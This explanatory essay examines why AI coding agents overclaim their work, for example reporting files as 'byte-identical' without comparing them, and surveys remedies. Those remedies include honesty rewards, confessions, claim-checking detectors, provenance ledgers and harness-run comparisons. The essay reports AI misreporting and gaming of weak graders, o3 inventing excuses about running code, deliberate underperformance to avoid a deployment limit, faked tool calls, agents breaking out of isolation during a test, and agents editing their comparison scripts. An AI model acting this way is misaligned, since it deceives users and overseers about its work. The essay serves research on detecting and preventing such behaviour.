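Identity claims could arise in the same way. When a user asks an agent to refactor a script "without changing its output", the transcript already contains that phrase as a goal. If the agent bases its report on the goal, it will write "refactored without changing the output" whether or not anyone compared the outputs. This is plausible but untested. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their data can't show whether the drift comes from training, from a way of summarising that relies on the plan, or from something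 else.

Poor summarising also does not explain why models in Anthropic's tests mentioned leaked answers less often when the system prompt described using them as cheating.

### Claims passed on from subagents

If a subagent reports that "the two files are identical", the main agent usually can't see whether the subagent ran `cmp` to compare them. It may repeat the claim anyway, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can do this.

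Mistakes accumulate when an agent combines many summaries. If each of ten summaries has an independent 10% chance of containing a false claim, a report that repeats all ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one. Agents also delegate often. When Smyth and colleagues let agents choose whether to use subagents, Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44.

But relaying doesn't explain why the subagent made the false claim. It also can't explain the many misleading reports from agents that worked alone.

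### Graders who can't see the work

In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program, decides which responses earn a reward. If the grader sees only the agent's report of its work, it can reward the agent only for sounding as if it had checked something, whether or not it did.

Suppose a grader gives a model 0 points for claiming "the files are byte-identical" if it discovers that the claim is false, and 1 point otherwise. If the files match half the time and the grader discovers 20% of false claims, an unchecked claim earns 0.9 points on average. Reporting that nobody compared the bytes would have to earn more than that to be the better strategy, and few graders would give that much to an agent that skipped the check. If the grader always runs `cmp`, the unchecked claim earns only 0.5 on average.

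OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the best-known case of a developer blaming this kind of training. In April 2025, Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3. The model often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running it. When users challenged it, it invented details, such as having used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce considered several causes. One was that o3's context no longer included its private reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had found an answer, it lacked access to the information it needed to reply truthfully. This would explain at least the later excuses.

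In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI confirms that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, and points mainly to reinforcement learning as the cause. Models may learn to be overconfident or to trick "fallible graders" because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI also says a model might pick up some deceptive habits earlier, from text written by people.

OpenAI tested o3 on tasks that it had made partly or wholly impossible. o3 gave a deceptive answer in 47% of the coding tasks, 61% of browsing tasks with broken tools and 87% of questions about a missing image. In a sample representing ordinary use, a monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged about 4.8% of responses as deceptive. GPT-5's thinking model did much better on all four measures, after training that included rewards for admitting failure. This suggests that rewards strongly affect honesty, but OpenAI also changed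 other things between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of o3's behaviour. OpenAI's explanation still deserves weight, because OpenAI, unlike outsiders, knows how o3 was trained.

### The human-feedback experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe the effect in an experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human judgements or on an automatic imitation of them. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

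For the programming task, the researchers first watched people check code and found that they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After training, the share of programs the judges approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more often correct. The judges became 18.3 points more likely to accept a wrong program, and about 24 points more likely to accept a wrong answer to the story questions.

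Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up may have produced much of this. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the training cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually didn't have enough of the story to determine the answer. The automatic grader had no access to the story. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time.

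They then gave the full stories to both the model and the grader, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose with the reward. When they brought back the shortened stories in the new set-up, accuracy dropped, but the original pattern of accuracy falling as reward rose did not return, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and didn't redo the study with human judges. The original researchers replied that people with little time can't check long texts either, and that shortening texts is common in practice.

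The critics are right that this is weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers would try to give the grader the information it needs. But the faulty set-up fairly closely resembles an unchecked identity claim, where neither the model writing the claim nor the grader has seen the bytes. The programming result is also relevant, because programs that pass two easy tests and fail harder ones match on the inputs tried without being equivalent. The critics think their objections probably explain less of this result. But none of the programs came with a claim of equivalence, so the experiment doesn't show that the training would produce one.

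### Saying and doing that always go together

A rival explanation does not require any grader to have been fooled. In most training on code, a successful run ends with both working code and a sentence reporting that it works. If the two nearly always appear together, the model may learn to write the sentence at the end of any run. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that training instils a goal or habit that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one in other situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard example, in which a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

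Even a grader that never reads the report can strengthen it. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) · Σ_t ∇ log p(token_t),

where R is the reward for the run, b is the average reward of comparable runs, and the sum covers every token the model wrote. Each token gets the same factor, including those in the closing report.

Suppose 60 of 100 runs pass the hidden tests, so that b = 0.6. All 60 successful runs end with "everything works". Of the 40 failed runs, 30 end with the same sentence and 10 with an admission of failure. "Everything works" then gets a total push of 60 × 0.4 − 30 × 0.6 = +6, and the admission gets 10 × (−0.6) = −6. In the failed runs, both sentences are penalized by 0.6 each time, so those runs don't teach the model to prefer the honest one. In the successful runs, only "everything works" is reinforced,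 and if the model can't clearly tell success from failure, the habit of saying it will spread to failed runs.

This account is simplified, and developers also train models on the quality of their reports. But it explains why overclaims would appear even when the grader is a reliable test suite. It also fits identity claims, because few coding tasks would penalise a model for writing "the rest of the file is unchanged" when a carriage return is missing. It does not easily explain reports that change depending on who will read them, since a mere habit shouldn't depend on the audience.

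Højmark and colleagues found that o3's honesty could depend on what it had been taught about its grader. They took versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, and the leadership demanded completing the task at all costs. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could complete the task only by using it. The choice of documents made little difference to the early version's behavior, but the late version was much more honest when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty.

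So by late in training, beliefs about the grader affected honesty, which supports the account based on rewards for apparent success. This doesn't rule out the habit, because both explanations could be true of the same model. Breaking an explicit promise is also more deliberate than adding "byte-identical" to a summary, so the experiment may be weak evidence about careless claims.

### Experiments on an identity claim

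Researchers could separate these causes with a variant of the test for false identity claims. An agent would correct one word in each of many files, half of them with Windows line endings, using an editing tool that silently removes carriage returns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of false claims from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 120 claims under each condition.

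| Change to the task | Result that would help separate the causes |
|---|---|
| Show the model the raw bytes of both versions | A large fall in false claims would point to poor access |
| Add a hash tool, without asking the agent to use it | Continued claims without using the tool would count against poor access |
| Put a failed comparison either early in a long transcript or just before the report | More false claims after the early comparison would point to poor summarising |
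| Lead one copy to believe that a program checks its report, and another that a person only reads it | More false claims for the human reader would point to rewards for apparent success |

Most coding agents can already run `sha256sum` to compare files, so their unchecked claims are some evidence that lack of access to a tool isn't the main obstacle. A dedicated hash tool would mainly test whether they skip the comparison because nothing prompts them to make it.

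Showing a model the raw bytes would work only if it can read them, and a recent experiment suggests that this depends on how they are displayed. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had six models edit compiled programs directly. Some runs gave them the raw bits, and others gave them a listing that prints each four-byte instruction in reverse byte order, so that `78 56 34 12` appears as `12345678`. The models made 228 edits with the bytes in the wrong order when they had the listing, and 14 when they had the bits alone. Claude Opus 5.5 made no such mistakes even with the listing. A researcher who shows a weaker model a reformatted dump could therefore think the model is ignoring the evidence when the display is the problem.

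Describing the grader in the prompt would be unwise, because models can treat such statements as suspect. Training models on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, is slower but more reliable.

The main prediction of the habit account is that the supposed reader makes no difference, so none of these changes tests it directly. A direct test would have to change the training. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same coding tasks with the same hidden tests, but for one copy leave the tokens of the closing report out of the sum in the formula above. If that copy made fewer false claims about unchanged files, the habit would have come from rewarding the report along with the code.

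## Making reports match the evidence

An agent can replace a false "byte-identical" with a true report by changing its work until the files match or by changing the sentence. A remedy may help with one and not the other. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, for example, the file reviews became more thorough, but the reviews that were still incomplete misled the user more often.

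### Rewarding an admission of failure

In ordinary training on code, a failed run may get no reward whether or not the model admits the failure. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after its experience with o3, OpenAI gave GPT-5's thinking model some tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the agent didn't have, and others were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool such as the web browser, or removed the image that a question was about.

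The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Sample representing ordinary use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, so the last row is a better guide to whether the honesty carried over. The rate in that row, measured by a monitor, fell by a little over half. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were right and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception is rarer in ordinary use than in that set, a larger share of its flags in ordinary use will be false alarms.

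This training is meant to make reports more accurate. It does little to improve the work itself, because no amount of effort would have completed the wholly impossible tasks.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that such a narrow correction can solve the problem. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released eleven months after GPT-5, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews and explicitly claimed a full review in 48.4%. Smyth and colleagues argue that models are under pressure to appear finished throughout the later stages of training. They also cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training removed the bad behaviour in tests that resembled chat, but not in tests where the model worked as an agent.

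The 93.6% is strong evidence that OpenAI hasn't solved the problem. It is weaker evidence that the training does nothing, because nobody has published results for a GPT-5.6 model trained without these rewards, which might have done even worse. The tasks also differ from those in training, since OverclaimBench's reviews were all possible and the agents stopped early. A model that has learned to say "I can't do this" may not have learned to say "I could have read the other 85 files, but I didn't." An unchecked identity claim is more like the second case, because the agent could have run `cmp`.

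OpenAI's measurements suggest some progress since GPT-5. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but it still did so in some serious cases. While working for OpenAI's staff, Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the known answer without calculating it.

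In its system card for the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reports larger gains. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to say so. Smyth and colleagues didn't test Astra, so it isn't clear whether these gains extend to long, tedious tasks that the model could have finished.

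### A second report that only has to be honest

A model's closing report is part of its answer, which training rewards for correctness, helpfulness and style, among other things. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes a separate output, called a confession, that training rewards only for honesty.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed and reports, with evidence, whether the answer followed each one. It also lists any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model can therefore be rewarded for an answer that cheats and rewarded again for a confession that reports the cheating.

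OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5's thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it broke an instruction in half the cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

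One of OpenAI's experiments involved false claims of exactness. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the sentences and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one, although the counts were wrong. In OpenAI's translation, the first sentence has 11 words:

> Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly. (12)

The grader was a weaker model that couldn't count well, so it often accepted false labels. As training continued, the answers scored better with this grader but worse with a stronger one. The same weak grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of the model's violations.

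*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may cheat on a task and still admit it because an honest confession is easier to produce than an honest solution. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then gets more reward on average. In the confession, denying the cheat might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily point to what it did, and the grader can easily confirm it. If the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time, admitting the cheat gets more reward than denying it.

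This argument is convincing when a model knows what it did wrong but weaker when it doesn't, and OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations came from genuine confusion. An agent that deleted 400 carriage returns without noticing wouldn't know to report it. A grader would also find "I followed every instruction" about as hard to check as the original answer. A confession might still help with identity claims, because the agent would have to give evidence that it changed nothing else, which might make it obvious that it never compared the two versions.

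Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

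Confessions make the record more accurate but don't improve the work itself. In the word-count experiment, the answers got worse while the confessions got better. The false "(12)" also stays in the letter, so the confession doesn't inform a user who never sees it.

### Asking for verified claims

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. The evidence on whether changing the prompt makes reports truer is mixed and mostly indirect.

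OverclaimBench asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to mention unread files. Even so, most of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The request may have helped a little, but the benchmark had no version without it for comparison. OpenAI says, in writing about sycophancy, that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training. A badly worded prompt may even backfire. In Anthropic's tests with leaked answers, the word "cheating" in the system prompt made models less open.

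The Astra system card reports a more encouraging result. OpenAI gave models office tasks with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. With the policy in the prompt, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs that ended in an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's share was already low and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These figures measure the models' actions, not the accuracy of their reports. OpenAI's products also include a standard prompt meant to prevent false reports, but the company ran Astra's deception tests without it, so those tests don't show how much the prompt helps.

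The approval policy named particular situations and what to do in them. By analogy, "run `cmp` against the saved original and quote its output" is probably a better instruction than "only make claims you have verified". It is also easier to check whether the agent followed it, because the command would appear in the transcript. It could improve the work as well as the report, since an agent that sees a difference at byte 8 can fix the line endings before it finishes.

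### Comparing each claim with the transcript

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports after an agent has written them. It receives the complete report and the transcript up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. It uses the categories of error that Yang and colleagues found in earlier reports to guide its search. For example, it checks whether a test result is for the version the agent delivered or an older one.

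For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims they had labelled by hand. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

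| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | about 60 | about 190 |
| Faithful claims flagged | about 40 | about 80 |

The last two rows are estimates based on the published rates.

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. In the code it had saved, more items loaded only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, but the plain request did not.

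FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`. This counted as a false alarm because the human annotators had accepted the claim, although the agent never looked for the file afterward. A stricter reader might have rejected the claim too, so some of the detector's "errors" are disagreements about how much evidence a claim needs.

These are good results, especially since the language-model judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested agreed with human coding only slightly more often than chance. But the same team designed the detector and labelled the claims, so, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the detector and the labels may share errors. The comparison also doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's instructions caused the difference.

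Most identity claims should be easy for such a detector to check, because a claim of "byte-identical" output is plainly unsupported if the transcript contains no comparison. It would be harder to catch an agent that ran `cmp` on two copies of the new output, because the detector would have to infer from the order of the commands that the original no longer existed.

FaithDetector on its own doesn't change the work or the report. If the harness returned FaithDetector's findings to the agent before delivery, the agent could correct the report or finish the work. Yang and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

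### Links from claims to records

Software can help a person find the evidence for a claim, rather than judge the claim itself. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside a coding agent. It copies the session's records using hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before and after each tool call. A model then sorts these records into a graph whose links show which command produced a file, which test checked it and which results support a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the report and click through to the original command output.

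In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and the first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which run had covered which behaviour. The same distinction matters for identity claims, because a comparison made before the last edit is not evidence about the final file.

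Kim and colleagues present two demonstrations but don't measure whether reviewers catch more mistakes. The copied records don't depend on what the agent says about itself, but a model links them and can make mistakes, so the reviewer still needs to open the records for any claim that matters.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests storing each claim with the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions it depends on and what it doesn't establish. The mechanism behind a matching hash is SHA-256, and one assumption is that somebody hashed the right file before the edit. The match doesn't establish what the program outputs on other inputs. Readers who see these details beside the claim are less likely to think "byte-identical" means more than it does.

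### Comparisons run by the harness

A harness could add the step that the Codex loop lacks, a comparison of the report with the files. Before the agent first edits a file, the harness would save a copy where the agent can't change it. When the model finishes, the harness would compare the copy with the current file and print the result under the report. If the misspelt letter had Windows line endings, the user might see this:

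```
Agent:    I fixed the typo, and every other byte of the file is unchanged.
Harness:  letter.txt: 400 of 400 lines changed, 18,400 -> 18,000 bytes
```

The second line comes from a program that read both files, so the model can't invent or miscopy the numbers. Hashes can work the same way. The model would write a placeholder in its report, and the harness would replace it with the hash it had computed. Version-control systems such as Git can already do much of this, as long as automatic line-ending conversion is off.

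Printing the result makes the report as a whole more accurate, even if the model's own sentence is false. If the harness also shows the result to the model before it finishes, the model can restore the carriage returns, which improves the work too.

This is simple for files that should stay the same but harder for a program's output, because the harness can't determine which inputs matter. A person or the agent has to choose them, and an agent could choose two easy ones.

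The records also need protection from the agent, because a transcript is reliable evidence only if the agent can't write to it directly. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be running in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. This was an extreme case, and nothing suggests that ordinary coding agents often fake their records.

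### A procedure for an identity claim

An agent or a person can support an identity claim in five steps:

1. Save the original before changing anything.
2. Produce the new version where it can't overwrite the original.
3. Compare the bytes.
4. Record the command, its output and its exit status.
5. State which files and inputs the comparison covered.

For the two CSV scripts, with the original saved as `old.py`, the middle steps take four commands:

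```
cd "$(mktemp -d)"                                  # a new, empty folder
python /work/old.py && mv people.csv before.csv
python /work/new.py && mv people.csv after.csv
cmp before.csv after.csv; echo "exit status $?"
```

Starting in an empty folder means that no old file can stand in for a missing one. Each output gets a new name as soon as its script succeeds, so the second script can't overwrite the first one's work. If either script fails, `cmp` can't find one of its files and exits with status 2. Here, both scripts run and the comparison finds the carriage return:

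```
before.csv after.csv differ: byte 8, line 1
exit status 1
```

The agent can now report the difference, or add `lineterminator="\n"` to the new script and run all four commands again. After that fix, `cmp` prints nothing and exits with status 0. A fair report would be: "For the two-row test table, the old and new scripts write byte-identical files (`cmp`, exit status 0). I haven't tried names that contain commas."

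The procedure can still fail. If the agent saved `old.py` after its first edit, it is comparing two edited versions. If it edits `new.py` after the comparison, the result is out of date, so the comparison should come last. A tool that shortens command output may hide the difference, as a user reported of rtk's `diff`. Conversely, a program that prints the current time will produce different output on every run even if nobody has changed it. Running the old script twice and comparing the results reveals this.

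A correct report can also lose its scope when another agent summarises it. "Byte-identical for the two-row test table" may become "output is byte-identical", and the next reader will see only the shorter version. Keeping the command next to the claim makes the omission easier to notice.

### The costs of checking

`cmp` is quick, but the procedure also has to run the old program. If that takes six hours, it may be reasonable to skip the comparison and say so. A detector such as FaithDetector needs a strong model to read a transcript that may contain more than a hundred tool calls. Running it is probably a waste for a small change that the user can check at a glance. It is easier to justify before a release, or when another agent will build on the report. If the claim turns out to be false, fixing the problem later can take more time than the check would have.

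False alarms also take up people's time. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested a system that compares claims with evidence and returns the doubtful ones to the author. The claims came from fact-checking collections, not from agents' reports. The system returned 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem (89%), but also 295 of the 900 that the evidence supported (33%). At those rates, if one claim in five had a problem, as in the reports that Yang and colleagues checked, about 60% of the returned claims would be false alarms. Authors who got that many would soon stop reading the warnings.

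An agent can avoid false claims by saying almost nothing, but a report like "I made some changes, but I can't guarantee the result" is nearly useless. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing graders with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too hedged. Graders should give the work the same score each time and give full marks for reporting only to the accurate report. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but one was missing. A good correction keeps the real additions and names the missing one, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide useful work.

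Using a detector in training also risks teaching the model to satisfy the detector instead of telling the truth. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate. Some judges are harder to mislead. In another experiment they cite, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, although more elaborate attacks did better.

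Even an imperfect detector would change the incentives considerably. In the earlier example of a grader that discovers 20% of false identity claims, an unchecked claim earned 0.9 points on average. At FaithDetector's recall of 87%, it would earn about 0.57, while an agent that ran `cmp` and reported the result truthfully could earn the full point. But that recall was measured on reports by agents that hadn't trained against the detector. Training against it would favour the kinds of false claim it missed, so its recall would probably fall.

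For identity claims, developers can avoid much of this by having the grader run `cmp` itself, since the wording of a report doesn't affect the result. The agent must not be able to change the saved original or the comparison script. Some agents in Heumann's decompilation project edited that script.
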